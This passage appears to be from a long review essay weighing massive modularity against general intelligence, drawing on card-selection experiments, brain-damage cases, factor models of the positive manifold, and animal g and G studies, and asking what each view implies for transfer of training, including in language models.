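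The ten billion plans are a serious problem for a blank slate, but much less of one for a learner that picks up the knowledge needed to narrow them down as it goes. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*, added that if general methods were enough for intelligence, fast computers running them would have become intelligent, and they had not. This was a reasonable point about programs that applied logic or probability theory directly, but it is now a weak one about general learning, since language models acquire most of their domain knowledge from text.

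The third argument starts from the fact that evolution changes organisms a little at a time. If every part of the mind depended on every other, a change that improved one ability would usually damage several others. Carruthers concludes that a mind as complex as ours must consist of parts that evolution can modify separately. Critics answer that many biological traits can't be modified separately. The number of lungs, for example, is tied to the body's left-right symmetry, and there seem to be limits on how far one brain area can grow without others growing too.

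Even if the argument succeeds, it applies to change over generations, not through training. Two parts that evolution can modify separately might still improve together when someone practises a skill that uses both.

### The card experiments

Cosmides and Tooby (2015) say they chose to study reasoning because most people regard it as the clearest case of a general ability. If even reasoning depended on specialised mechanisms, any general intelligence would have to be fairly weak, since a powerful one would have made those mechanisms unnecessary.

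They used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1966. Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet (2012) give a typical version in *Rethinking Rationality*. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and you see E, C, 5 and 4. Which cards do you have to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other? The answer is E and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule. Most people choose E, but a large majority leave out 4, and many add 5, which can't break the rule.

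In Cosmides and colleagues' summary, between 5% and 30% of people get rules like this right, and everyday content such as "if I eat cereal, then I drink orange juice" hardly helps. But 65% to 80% succeed when the rule is a social contract, which lets someone take a benefit only if they meet a requirement, and the correct cards to turn over are those that could reveal a cheat. This is true even of completely unfamiliar contracts, such as "if you get a tattoo on your face, then I'll give you cassava root".

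One rival explanation is that people are good at reasoning about permission in general, whether or not anybody could cheat. Cosmides and colleagues tested this with permission rules that differed in small ways. They gave each person one puzzle, with 25 people for each version of the tribal rule and 33 or 34 for each version of the school rule.

| Rule | Situation | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To do this, you must tie a red rock to your ankle | Going out at night | 80% |
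| | Staying home at night | 52% |
| | Taking out the garbage | 44% |
| | Taking out the garbage, which the tribe considers dangerous | 72% |
| To attend the good school, a pupil must live in its town | Mothers handle their own children's papers and may cheat | 68% |
| | Angry volunteers may break the rule to cause trouble | 45% |
| | Absent-minded volunteers may make mistakes | 27% |

Every row is a permission rule, so these results are hard to explain if people use a single mechanism for all such rules. The researchers conclude that one mechanism detects cheats and a separate one detects people in danger, which would explain the fourth row. The samples are small, though, and going out and staying home differ by seven people out of 25. Also, 52% is well above the 5% to 30% for ordinary rules, so something other than cheater detection probably also helped.

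Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Use or misuse of the selection task*, explain the earlier results differently. Many of the experiments had asked people directly to find cheats, meaning anyone who took the benefit without meeting the requirement. People could do this by picking the cards that showed either the benefit taken or the requirement unmet, which is sorting and takes no reasoning about "if" and "then". To test this explanation, Sperber and Girotto told 100 Italian students about Paolo, who keeps a card for each of his online orders. Some students looked for orders that Paolo had paid for and not received, and 68% succeeded. Others looked for an arbitrary category, orders of food that wasn't Italian, and 91% succeeded. In a third group, who looked for gliders among cards describing vehicles, 73% succeeded.

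In a second experiment, students imagined swapping potatoes for corn. In one version, 43% picked the cards that could reveal a cheat when asked who had cheated. When asked who had made an exchange, none picked those cards, and 53% picked the cards that could reveal a completed exchange. This result counts against the claim that people who recognise an exchange automatically look for cheats.

Sperber, a leading supporter of massive modularity, and Girotto say that nobody had properly tested the cheater-detection hypothesis, not that it is false. They think people mostly choose whichever cards seem relevant once they have understood the story. This objection is weaker against the 2010 red-rock experiment, where every group answered the same question, whether anyone had broken the law. But the wording of a rule can also change which cards seem relevant, so the experiment doesn't rule out their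 explanation.

Both sides accept that people who can solve one problem often fail another with the same logical form but different content. This may be the most useful result for understanding transfer, because it means that people don't apply whatever ability they have everywhere it would work.

### Selective deficits

Brain damage offers more direct evidence, at least for perception, but one patient with prosopagnosia isn't enough to establish a module for recognising faces. Faces might be the hardest things to tell apart, so mild damage to a general recognition system would show up there first. To rule this out, researchers look for patients with the opposite deficit. In 1997, Moscovitch, Winocur and Behrmann described a man known as C.K. who could no longer recognise many everyday objects but recognised faces normally. This should not happen if faces were just harder to tell apart.

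The main rival theory is that the damaged system handles any category in which a person has become expert. The brain area most closely associated with faces, in the fusiform gyrus, also responds to birds and cars, more strongly in people who know a lot about them. But in 1993 McNeil and Warrington described a patient who lost the ability to recognise people's faces, later took up sheep farming, and learned to recognise his sheep. His case is difficult to fit into this theory.

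Neither theory settles where the face mechanism comes from. Brain damage can also selectively impair reading, and writing is only about 5,000 years old, far too recent for evolution to have produced a reading module, so learning must have built what the damage destroyed. Faces may involve both evolution and learning. Arcaro, Livingstone and colleagues reported in 2017 that monkeys raised without seeing faces didn't develop the usual face-selective brain patches. But human babies less than ten minutes old turn towards face-like patterns more than towards scrambled ones. Perhaps evolution supplies the interest in faces and experience builds most of the mechanism for recognising them.

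For reasoning, the evidence from deficits is weaker. Cosmides and Tooby point to autism. A three-year-old who sees a cartoon character looking at one of four sweets will say that the character wants that one. Many autistic people in these experiments, even those with normal IQs, could tell which sweet he was looking at but answered at random about which he wanted. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, show roughly the reverse. They understand other people well but have great difficulty with simple spatial tasks. But autism also comes with differences in perception and planning, so it's not a clean loss of one module. One study found that brain damage had impaired reasoning about social contracts but not about precautions, though such patients tend to have other social difficulties too. The encyclopedia concludes that there is little evidence of this kind for modules in high-level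 thought.

### Shared regions and rewired cortex

Brain imaging also reveals mechanisms that look general. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013) scanned people while they did a range of demanding tasks, including arithmetic, holding information in memory and ignoring distractions. In each person, the same patches of the frontal and parietal lobes became more active as the tasks got harder. These patches often lay right next to specialised ones. This overlap is not conclusive, because each point in a scan covers a huge number of neurons, and different neurons might work on different tasks. Still, the simplest reading is that the brain has both specialised and general parts.

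Other experiments suggest that a piece of cortex, the brain's outer layer, can take on work it doesn't normally do. Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) operated on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the part of one hemisphere that normally handles sound. They trained the ferrets to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light, with the light reaching only the normal hemisphere. When a light later reached only the rewired hemisphere, the ferrets went to the spout for light. Something similar happens in people without surgery. Cohen and colleagues (1997) found that magnetic pulses that disrupted the visual cortex caused people blind from an early age to make mistakes reading Braille.

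Jacob Cannell made these findings central to *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a 2015 essay on LessWrong. He contrasts evolved modularity with a universal learning hypothesis, in which people learn all their significant mental algorithms. Under this hypothesis, only the learning machinery, the system of rewards, a rough initial layout and a small library of simple circuits are innate. An adult brain would still contain modules, because parts that receive different inputs learn to do different things, but evolution would not have designed most of these modules.

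A universal learner can produce specialists, which is a good answer to the argument that specialists beat generalists. But this answer may understate how much specialization is innate. The rewired ferrets saw less sharply than normal ones, which suggests that the auditory cortex was not a perfect substitute. At about two and a half months, infants also expect solid objects not to pass through one another, an expectation that is either innate or learned very quickly. Supporters of massive modularity can accept much of the evidence for learning, since Carruthers doesn't require modules to be innate, but the more of it they accept, the less their view differs from Cannell's.

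### How specialists could handle something new

Fodor objected in 2000 that a mind made only of specialised modules couldn't work, because something has to send each problem to the right module. Suppose a colleague says, "I'll cover your shift on Friday if you do mine on Monday." Before a cheater-detection module can check for cheating, some other mechanism has to recognise the offer as an exchange. Exchanges have no particular look or sound, so the mechanism would have to be able to consider almost anything. That would make it general, and the mind would not be made only of modules.

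Clark Barrett's reply compares modules to enzymes. Molecules float about, and each enzyme binds to the ones that fit, without anything directing them to it. In the same way, perceptual systems could post their results in a shared workspace, and each module could respond to whatever matches its template, so no dispatcher would be needed. But the proposal doesn't fully explain how a module's template could match every way of proposing an exchange, and it makes the shared workspace an important general part of the system.

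People also do things that no module evolved to do. Cosmides and Tooby call this improvisational intelligence and contrast it with dedicated intelligence, which solves one recurring kind of problem. Their example is a !Kung San hunter in southern Africa who tips his arrows with poison from the larvae of a local beetle. Evolution can't have prepared anyone to use that particular beetle on an arrow.

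Cosmides and Tooby suggest that people improvise by combining the work of specialised systems. A mind with many such systems can view the same thing in many ways, for instance a man as a physical object, an animal, a son or someone with beliefs. Each element of a new situation is familiar to some system, and only the arrangement is new. If this is right, people should improvise well when they know the elements and get stuck when an element is itself new. Cosmides and Tooby think this is what happens.

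The combination requires a way to keep track of when information is true, which they call scope syntax. "The mushrooms are edible" may be true here and fatally wrong three miles away, so the mind has to store the fact with a tag for where it applies. Other tags mark what someone else believes, or what is only imagined. A parent can picture a knife at the edge of a counter and infer that a toddler would reach for it, without coming to believe that the child is hurt.

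Cosmides and Tooby admit that nobody has a full account of how this works, but the mechanisms they describe sound partly general. Tags for place, time and source would be useful whether the subject is mushrooms, arrows or contract law, and Cosmides and Tooby also allow for general rules of inference that operate among the specialised mechanisms. Their position is therefore closer to a mixture of specialised and general mechanisms than the phrase "massive modularity" suggests.

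### What each view implies for transfer

If evolution fixed the modules, none of them is for calculus or contract law. People must do both by combining older mechanisms with a lot of learned knowledge, and we can't tell from the theory which mechanisms calculus and contract law share.

A simple example shows how much this leaves open. Suppose that maths and law each rely on ten parts of the mind, four of which they share, and that every part contributes equally. If training in maths improves all ten of its parts by the same amount, law gains four-tenths as much as maths, a transfer ratio of 0.4. If training improves only the six parts that law doesn't use, the ratio is 0. If it improves only the four shared parts, the ratio is 1. The architecture is the same in all three cases. (Shared parts like these could also make people's scores on different tests correlate, which critics often cite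 against massive modularity.)

Fodor's view is no more definite about whether skills transfer. In his account, maths and law both depend on non-modular central systems, but training in maths does not necessarily improve a mechanism that law also uses.

If a general learner builds the modules, the outcome depends on what it learns and in what order. This case is more relevant to AI, because a language model has no evolved modules, such as a cheater detector, and any specialised parts inside it come from its design and training. A general learner could form separate mechanisms for maths and law, or one that serves both. Even a very specialised mechanism can have wide effects. The parts of the brain that learn to recognise written words are useless for recognising faces, but they let a child learn law, chemistry and other subjects from books.

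## Correlations among people's test scores

Critics of massive modularity often begin with the positive manifold, the finding that people's scores on different mental tests all correlate positively. They ask why people who are good at vocabulary, arithmetic or mental rotation tend to be good at the other two if separate modules handle each. In Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman recalls asking John Tooby at a 2006 conference what he made of general intelligence. Tooby answered, "To heck if I know!" Psychologists have proposed at least four explanations for the correlations, and some of them are compatible with a mind that consists only of modules.

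### Spearman's schoolboys

In 1904 Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared boys' results in four school subjects at an English preparatory school with their musical talent and their ability to tell apart two notes of nearly the same pitch. These are the correlations he found:

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classics | – | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
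| French | 0.83 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | – | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | – | 0.40 |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | – |

The correlations are all positive and average 0.61, so the first component accounts for at least 68% of the variance. But the main pitch results come from a sample of only 22 boys.

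Spearman noticed that the numbers almost always get smaller towards the right and towards the bottom. He explained this by supposing that each score combines one common factor with something specific to the test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their correlations with the common factor. For example, if one test correlates with the factor at 0.9 and another at 0.6, they correlate with each other at 0.54. Tests that depend more on the factor therefore correlate more strongly with the other tests. Spearman concluded that dissimilar tests correlate because all of them depend on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". He left open whether there was one function or several, and declined to discuss what it was.

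Later researchers used larger and more varied sets of tests and found that a single factor couldn't fully explain the correlations, because similar tests correlate more strongly than it predicts. In 1993 the psychologist John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 400 data sets in which he arranged abilities in three levels. *Intelligence in Multiple Dimensions* (Geary, 2025) describes this hierarchy as having narrow abilities such as arithmetic and geometry at the bottom, broad ones such as mathematical ability in the middle, and g at the top.

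Krakauer says the first component usually accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in people's test scores. Ten tests would produce a share in that range if every pair had the same correlation, between 0.33 and 0.56. In *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), the statistician Cosma Shalizi puts the typical share lower, at about a third. The two figures may conflict less than they seem to, because factor analysis excludes variance specific to one test from the common factor's share. If ten tests all correlate at 0.33, the first component accounts for 40% of the variance, but the common factor accounts for only 33%.

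Data on physical tests fit Chollet's example from sport. In *Factors of mental and physical abilities*, dynomight (2021) collected three studies in which students took tests such as pull-ups and hand grip. Most of the tests correlated positively with each other, and none correlated negatively.

### A common cause

The most popular explanation is that g is a real attribute of a person that affects performance on every test. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) compare the tests, on this view, to mediocre thermometers, whose readings correlate because they all respond to temperature. The alternative is that g is like an economic index, which summarises companies' performance but doesn't cause it.

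Researchers have suggested that the common cause of these correlations is mental speed, working memory (the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time), brain size or the efficiency of neurons. There is evidence that all of these matter, but no consensus that any of them is the cause.

A common cause is compatible with a completely modular mind, because the cause needn't be a mechanism for thinking. Kaufman mentions harmful mutations and developmental problems that affect many mechanisms at once. Someone with fewer of these would have better modules for everything, and g would measure the general condition of the brain. A commenter on dynomight's essay adds that many separate influences can act like one cause. Sunlight, friction and chemical reactions can all heat an object, and in the same way, many different genes could each raise all of a person's abilities.

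### Overlapping samples of modules

*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) reports that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised by 1914 that the correlations didn't require a general factor. In his model the mind has a huge number of small, independent elements, and each test uses a sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

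The size of the correlation is easy to derive. Suppose there are N modules, and people's strengths in them are completely uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. Every test uses each module with probability p, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in the modules used. (Shalizi recommends this kind of random sampling in *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) because it's easier to analyse than Thomson's own version.) A test uses about pN modules, so its scores have a variance of about pN. Two tests share about p²N modules, and only these contribute to their covariance, the amount by which the scores vary together. The correlation is therefore

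r = p²N / pN = p

With 1,000 modules and p = 0.5, each test uses about 500 modules and shares about 250 of them with any other test, so the correlation is 250/500 = 0.5. The first principal component of ten such tests explains 55% of the variance, which is well within the usual range for people. Yet the modules all vary independently, and only about one in a thousand contributes to all ten tests. Hanson was therefore right that independent modules can produce a general factor.

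The model also explains Spearman's ordering. If one test uses a fraction p of the modules and another uses a fraction q, their scores correlate at √p × √q. As in Spearman's theory, this is the product of two numbers, one for each test, so the tests that use the most modules will seem to depend most on g.

Shalizi simulated a version of the model with 11 tests, 2,766 independent abilities and 1,000 imaginary people. In the first run, one factor described 48% of the variance, and by a standard statistical check, no second factor was needed. Over a thousand further runs, one factor described an average of 29% of the variance.

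Shalizi points out that real intelligence tests fail that check, so purely random sampling is too simple. Two vocabulary tests presumably share more modules than a vocabulary test and a drawing test do, which would explain why Carroll needed broad abilities between the narrow ones and g. Each test also has to use a large share of the modules, between 33% and 56%, for the first component of ten tests to explain 40% to 60% of the variance. That seems implausible if the modules include specialists for recognising faces or detecting cheats, but more plausible if they are only the parts of the mind that written tests tend to need.

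Thomson didn't regard his model as a literal description of the mind. In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) argues that it merely restates Spearman's ideas from a different starting point. That is fair for the correlations, but practice can affect a single cause very differently from a thousand modules.

### Process overlap

In 2016 Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a version of the sampling model in which tests in different domains overlap mainly in executive processes, rather than at random. These processes control attention and keep track of goals and intermediate results. Each test also uses processes specific to its domain, but the executive processes can act as a bottleneck, because a person who keeps losing track of the intermediate steps will fail a maths problem however much maths they know.

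In this account, g summarises the overlap and does not correspond to any single process. The account describes a mixed architecture of general mechanisms and modules, so it fits the brain scans that showed both shared and specialised areas.

### Abilities that help one another

Abilities might also correlate because they help each other grow. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), introduce this idea, called mutualism, with an analogy to lakes. A survey of many lakes might find that water quality, plant life and fish numbers all correlate. The parts of a lake affect each other, so the correlations don't have to come from a single hidden variable that makes some lakes better than others. Something similar may happen as children develop. Better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, and better strategies help the child use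 short-term memory more efficiently.

In the model each ability grows quickly at first and then levels off. Its final level is

xᵢ = Kᵢ + M × (the sum of the other abilities' levels)

where Kᵢ is the level that ability i would reach on its own and M is the strength of the help. (The full model allows a different M for every pair.) The values of K differ from person to person and are independent of one another, so nothing general is built in.

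Suppose there are ten abilities, their K values vary equally, and M is 0.075. Solving the ten equations gives a correlation of 0.50 between every pair of abilities, so the first component explains 55% of the variance, the same as in the sampling example. Such weak help is enough because each ability is helped by nine others, which have also been helped. According to van der Maas and colleagues' 2017 paper, many of the links can be missing and a few can be negative, as when practising chess leaves less time for other things.

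### Telling the explanations apart

Correlations among test scores are of little use for deciding whether minds are modular or general. *Measuring mental capacity*, the follow-up to *A New Lease of Life*, compares Thomson's model with Spearman's and finds them statistically indistinguishable, although they imply radically different things about the brain. A mutualism model with links of equal strength also predicts the same correlations as a single common cause that affects every test equally.

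Some evidence favours one account over another. Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised several objections to sampling, which van der Maas and colleagues repeat in their 2006 paper. Some very narrow tests depend strongly on g, although sampling suggests that only tests using many elements should. Some apparently unrelated tests correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Brain damage can impair one ability and leave the rest intact. By 2017 van der Maas was less sure that these claims were robust. Process overlap can explain why the narrow tests depend on g, if they rely heavily on executive processes. The evidence from brain damage seems more serious. If recognising faces and recognising everyday objects both draw at random on the same thousand small elements, it is hard to explain how someone could lose only the second ability.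 This would not be a problem if the two tasks used larger, specialised parts.

Mutualism predicts that a child who is ahead in one ability will later gain more in another. Rogier Kievit and colleagues tested this in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (2017). People who started with better vocabularies improved more in reasoning (r = 0.20), and people who started with better reasoning improved more in vocabulary (r = 0.14). Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight. Their simulations showed that if a rival model had been true, data of this kind would almost certainly have favoured it.

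The effects are small, but mutualism requires only small ones. A more serious problem is that nobody experimentally raised the children's vocabularies, so a good school or a home full of books could have given a child both a large vocabulary early on and better reasoning later, without either ability helping the other.

Kaufman and his colleagues tested whether g predicts performance on the card puzzles that Cosmides and Tooby had used as evidence for modules. They gave people 70 problems about arbitrary rules, precautions and social exchanges. As in earlier experiments, people found the precaution and exchange problems much easier than the arbitrary ones. But people with higher g were more accurate on all three kinds, including the exchange problems that a cheater-detection module is supposed to handle. This is evidence against a module that solves exchange problems by itself, but it is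 compatible with one that makes them easier for everyone, because people would still have to read the story and keep track of the rule.

### What training would do

The clearest way to distinguish the accounts would be to improve one ability through training and see which others improve. But each account allows a range of outcomes, depending on what the training changes. In the table, every pair of tests correlates at 0.50.

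| Explanation of the correlations | What training improves | Transfer ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common cause | Only skills specific to the trained test | 0 |
| Common cause | Only the common cause | 1 |
| Sampling, p = 0.5 | Only modules that the untrained test doesn't use | 0 |
| Sampling, p = 0.5 | All of the trained test's modules equally | 0.5 |
| Mutualism, M = 0.075 | One ability, with time for the others to respond | 0.19 |

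Suppose mental speed causes the positive manifold and people can't train their mental speed. Their scores will correlate strongly, but practising one test will improve their scores only on that test, so there will be no transfer. If people could train their mental speed, the same correlations would occur with complete transfer.

The sampling results work like the earlier example in which maths and law shared four parts out of ten, except that two tests now share a fraction p of their modules. Suppose p = 0.5 and training improves only modules that a second test doesn't use. A third test would probably use about half of those modules, so scores on it would improve. With ten tests, only about one of a test's 500 modules is used by none of the others. In this model, then, gains confined to one test must come almost entirely from outside the shared pool, such as from knowledge or a trick that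 helps only on that test.

Process overlap is similar, except that how far an improvement spreads depends on which kind of process improves. Better control of attention should help in many domains, while learning more geometry should help mainly with geometry. Experiments on schooling and practice are needed to find out which kind of change training usually produces.

Mutualism is the only one of the four in which improving one ability always helps the others, provided that the links between them are positive and still active. Even then, the transfer ratio in the example is only 0.19, much lower than the correlation of 0.50. The links may also operate only during childhood, in which case training one ability in an adult would not improve the others.

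A large g is therefore compatible with a mind made entirely of modules, and we can infer little about transfer from it. A first component that explains 55% of the variance in test scores can occur with a transfer ratio of 0, 0.19, 0.5 or 1.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

A general factor describes how people differ from one another, whereas transfer is a change within one person. The same two variables can even correlate in opposite directions across people and within one person. For example, people who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than slow typists because they have had more practice, but any one person makes more mistakes when they try to type faster.

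Van der Maas and colleagues point out that we could know exactly how people solve arithmetic problems without knowing why some people do it better. Conversely, we learn almost nothing about how anyone plays chess from knowing that stronger players have usually trained more. Geary adds that two people with similar g scores might have different strengths and weaknesses, so the same training could help them in different ways.

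Patterns between people and within a person can differ because they have different causes. Schmiedek and colleagues give the example of genes, which vary between people but stay the same in each person from day to day. If genetic differences produced the whole positive manifold, they still wouldn't explain why someone did better in June than in May. The weather can change a person's performance from one day to the next, but it can't explain differences between people who live in the same town. Motivation can explain both kinds of variation.

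This is probably partly why g was so much weaker in the daily scores of each of Schmiedek and colleagues' 101 volunteers than in the differences between them. The within-person patterns also varied a great deal. One volunteer's memory and speed might rise and fall together while another's did not, so no single within-person pattern could replace the one found between people.

Their results for perceptual speed, measured by how quickly people could tell whether two strings or pictures were the same, depended heavily on the method. In the differences between people, speed correlated at 0.27 with the general factor. In the average pattern of daily scores, the correlation was 0.55, but it fell to −0.06 when the researchers removed gradual trends and kept only the day-to-day ups and downs. Much of the correlation in the daily scores therefore came from gradual changes, probably including improvement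 with practice. The volunteers had practised all nine tasks for about six months, so their scores could rise together even if practice on one task didn't improve performance on the others.

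## Correlations within and between animal species

Researchers routinely do experiments on mice that would be impossible with people, such as raising them in identical conditions, drugging them or training them for weeks, and then measure how their scores change. They can also compare species, whose brains differ in size far more than people's do. This lets them test whether individuals within a species that do well on one task tend to do well on others, and whether the same is true of species. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, use g for a general factor among individuals and G for one among species.

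Correlations between species can differ from correlations within them. Suppose three species average 10, 20 and 30 points on both a memory test and a tool-use test, but within each species the animals with better memories are no better with tools. The species' averages then correlate at 1, while the correlation within each species is 0.

### Test batteries for mice

In 2003, Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks. The mice had to fear a signal, avoid an unpleasant place, tell odours apart and find their way around two kinds of maze. The researchers chose a genetically varied strain because nearly identical mice might not have differed enough to show a pattern. According to the group's later review, *The causes of variation in learning and behavior*, scores on all the tasks correlated positively, and a single factor explained 38% of the differences between animals.

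The 38% figure for mice is close to the 40% often reported for people, but the mice took only five tasks, and using fewer tasks raises the share for a given average correlation. If the 38% is the share of variance explained by a first principal component, the average correlation between the mouse tasks is at most (5 × 0.38 − 1) / 4, or about 0.23. For ten human tests with a share of 40%, the limit is about 0.33.

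Bold or energetic mice might do better at everything without learning any faster. To check this, Matzel's group took 21 other measurements from 43 mice, including running speed, balance and signs of fear. Burkart and colleagues report that g didn't reflect general activity, physical ability or fear, although mice with higher g explored more. In later experiments, anti-anxiety drugs and early exposure to new environments each made mice explore more, but neither improved their learning. Boldness therefore doesn't seem to produce g in these mice.

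Attention is a better candidate. Mice with higher g were better at ignoring distracting cues, and in 2010 the group found that training the working memory of 29 mice raised their g scores, largely by improving this kind of attention. The effect was smaller when the training required less attention. This looks like transfer through a general mechanism, although the sample was small and both the training and the tests were laboratory learning tasks. Burkart and colleagues also propose testing transfer more directly by teaching animals to solve a problem in one domain and seeing whether they apply the solution in another. As of 2017, they knew of no study of rodents or primates that had compared this ability with g.

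Wild mice gave a different result. In *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, the first component explained only 20.4% of the variance, and some tasks didn't contribute to it positively. The study concludes that it found no g, partly because it requires the first component to explain more than 30%. That threshold means little without the number of tasks, but scores on one task also poorly predicted scores on another. This may be because wild animals have more varied experiences than laboratory mice, so each may have practised different skills.

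### Conflicting results from apes

Two studies of chimpanzees reached opposite conclusions using much the same tests. Herrmann and colleagues (2010), in *The Structure of Individual Differences in the Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children on 15 tasks. Some tasks involved the physical world, such as remembering where food was, and others involved other individuals, such as following someone's gaze. Both species had a factor for spatial tasks. The chimpanzees had one other factor, and the children had two others, one physical and one social. Burkart and colleagues point out that this analysis didn't find g in the children either, so it is weak evidence that chimpanzees in particular lack it.

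Hopkins and colleagues (2014), in *Chimpanzee intelligence is heritable*, gave 13 tasks from a slightly modified version of the battery to 99 other chimpanzees, and this time a general factor appeared. It appeared again when 86 of the animals repeated the tests two years later. According to Language Log's *When half of a quarter is all, or at least mostly*, the first of four components accounted for 23.6% of the variance in the chimpanzees' scores, and genetic differences explained about 54% of the variation in that component.

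Part of the conflict is statistical. Herrmann's group assigned tasks to domains in advance and tested how well the scores fitted, whereas Hopkins's group derived the groupings from the scores. The results also depend on whether researchers "rotate" the factors, or redraw them so that each lines up with a cluster of similar tasks. Rotated factors describe the data equally well but divide a general factor among the clusters. Hopkins's rotated results seemed to show no general factor, but the unrotated results from the same chimpanzees showed one.

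The inclusion of social tasks may matter more. Bohn, Völter and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, gave six tasks to 48 apes from four species in ten sessions over a year and a half. When they combined these with other tests of the same animals, they found substantial positive correlations among the non-social tasks, but the social tasks didn't correlate with the non-social ones or with one another. This is some evidence against g, but it doesn't support a single social module either, since the social tasks should then correlate with one another unless the module works equally well in every ape.

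### How strong the correlations are

In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive abilities. The average correlation was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). They call this relatively weak support for general intelligence, and warn that factor analysis can produce spurious results when misapplied.

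A later reanalysis of the same collection, which covers four mammals, seven birds and a fish, reported a general factor that explained 30% of the variance. The two conclusions sound opposed, but they are probably close to the same result in different units. This is how large a first component would be if every pair of tasks correlated at 0.185:

| Number of tasks | Share at a correlation of 0.185 | Share if the tasks are unrelated |
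| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 46% | 33% |
| 5 | 35% | 20% |
| 10 | 27% | 10% |

Animal batteries are often small, so shares of 30% to 40% are what we should expect from weak correlations.

Unreliable tasks could make the correlation look weaker than it is. If animals' scores on each of two tasks correlate at only 0.5 with their own scores on a repeat, a true correlation of 0.37 between the two abilities will appear as about 0.185. Researchers have often tested each animal only once, so they can't estimate the tasks' reliability and correct for it. Cauchoix, Chaine and Morand-Ferron (2018) gathered 44 studies of whether individuals perform consistently, covering just 25 species.

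Motivation, by contrast, can inflate the correlation, since a hungry animal may work harder at every task rewarded with food. It can also create differences unrelated to ability. In marmosets and related species, for instance, females outperform males at solving problems, but males spend more time watching for danger. The difference disappeared when researchers accounted for whether the males were attending to the test. Because these biases work in opposite directions, the true average correlation could be higher or lower than 0.185.

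The most surprising claim comes from *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2024), which reanalysed an experiment in which one sample of bees learned about colours and another about odours. The bees learned which of two stimuli came with sugar, and then had to learn the reverse. In a third task, each of two stimuli brought a reward on its own, but the two together did not. One factor explained 46.8% of the variance in performance with colours and 52.3% with odours, which the paper compares with 45.9% in a large meta-analysis of people.

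This comparison deserves little weight. The effective samples were only 29 and 21 bees. Three tasks give only three correlations, which a single factor can usually reproduce exactly if all are positive, so one factor was almost bound to fit. In the odour sample, the factor correlated at 0.997 with the first task, so it was practically the same as simple associative learning. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, raises this problem more generally, since tasks that all depend on associative learning may correlate even if nothing broader connects them. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues themselves accept that motivation or motor skill could explain the bees' results, and call for replication.

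### Comparisons between species

The correlations between species look much stronger. In 2006 Deaner and colleagues combined the results of nine kinds of laboratory test on 24 groups of primates, mostly genera. Burkart and colleagues report that a single G factor correctly predicted 85% of the species rankings, with the great apes ranked highest. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) counted cases of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and getting at hidden or enclosed food in published reports on 62 primate species. One factor explained 65% of the variance. If that factor is the first principal component of the five measures, their average correlation could be as high as 0.56, about three times Poirier and colleagues' figure for individuals.

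The two versions of G also correlate with each other and with brain size. This agreement is probably the best evidence that G isn't just an artefact of laboratory testing, since one version came from experiments on captive animals and the other from reports of animal behaviour.

Some of the gap between 0.56 and 0.185 must come from the method. Averaging over many animals removes much of the noise in individual scores. The sample also runs from lemurs to chimpanzees, and such wide variation raises correlations, just as mixing pupils of different ages does. When Amici and colleagues (2012) analysed 17 tasks and 99 individuals from only seven species of monkeys and apes, they found neither g nor G. Burkart and colleagues suggest that these species were too similar for G to be detectable over individual noise and each species' specialisations. If they are right, G is clearest when the comparison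 includes very different brains.

Shared ancestry makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If the common ancestor of gorillas and chimpanzees evolved a bigger brain and better abilities of every kind, both species inherited the results of one event, so we shouldn't count them as independent confirmations. Statisticians can correct for this with a family tree of the species. Burkart and colleagues still found a strong relationship between Deaner's G and a separate measure of self-control after making this correction.

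The psychologist Euan Macphail went further and claimed that non-human vertebrates don't differ in intelligence at all. He argued that we can't rule out that a species scores badly because it sees the test poorly, can't handle the equipment or doesn't care about the reward. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* reviews his claim and recommends comparing specific, measurable capacities instead. Burkart and colleagues reply that this problem affects some tasks less than others. In reversal learning, an animal has to learn which of two objects hides food before the experimenter switches them. An animal that can't see the objects or doesn't want the food never reaches the second stage. Reversal learning was also the task most closely associated with Deaner's G.

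### The argument for general intelligence in animals

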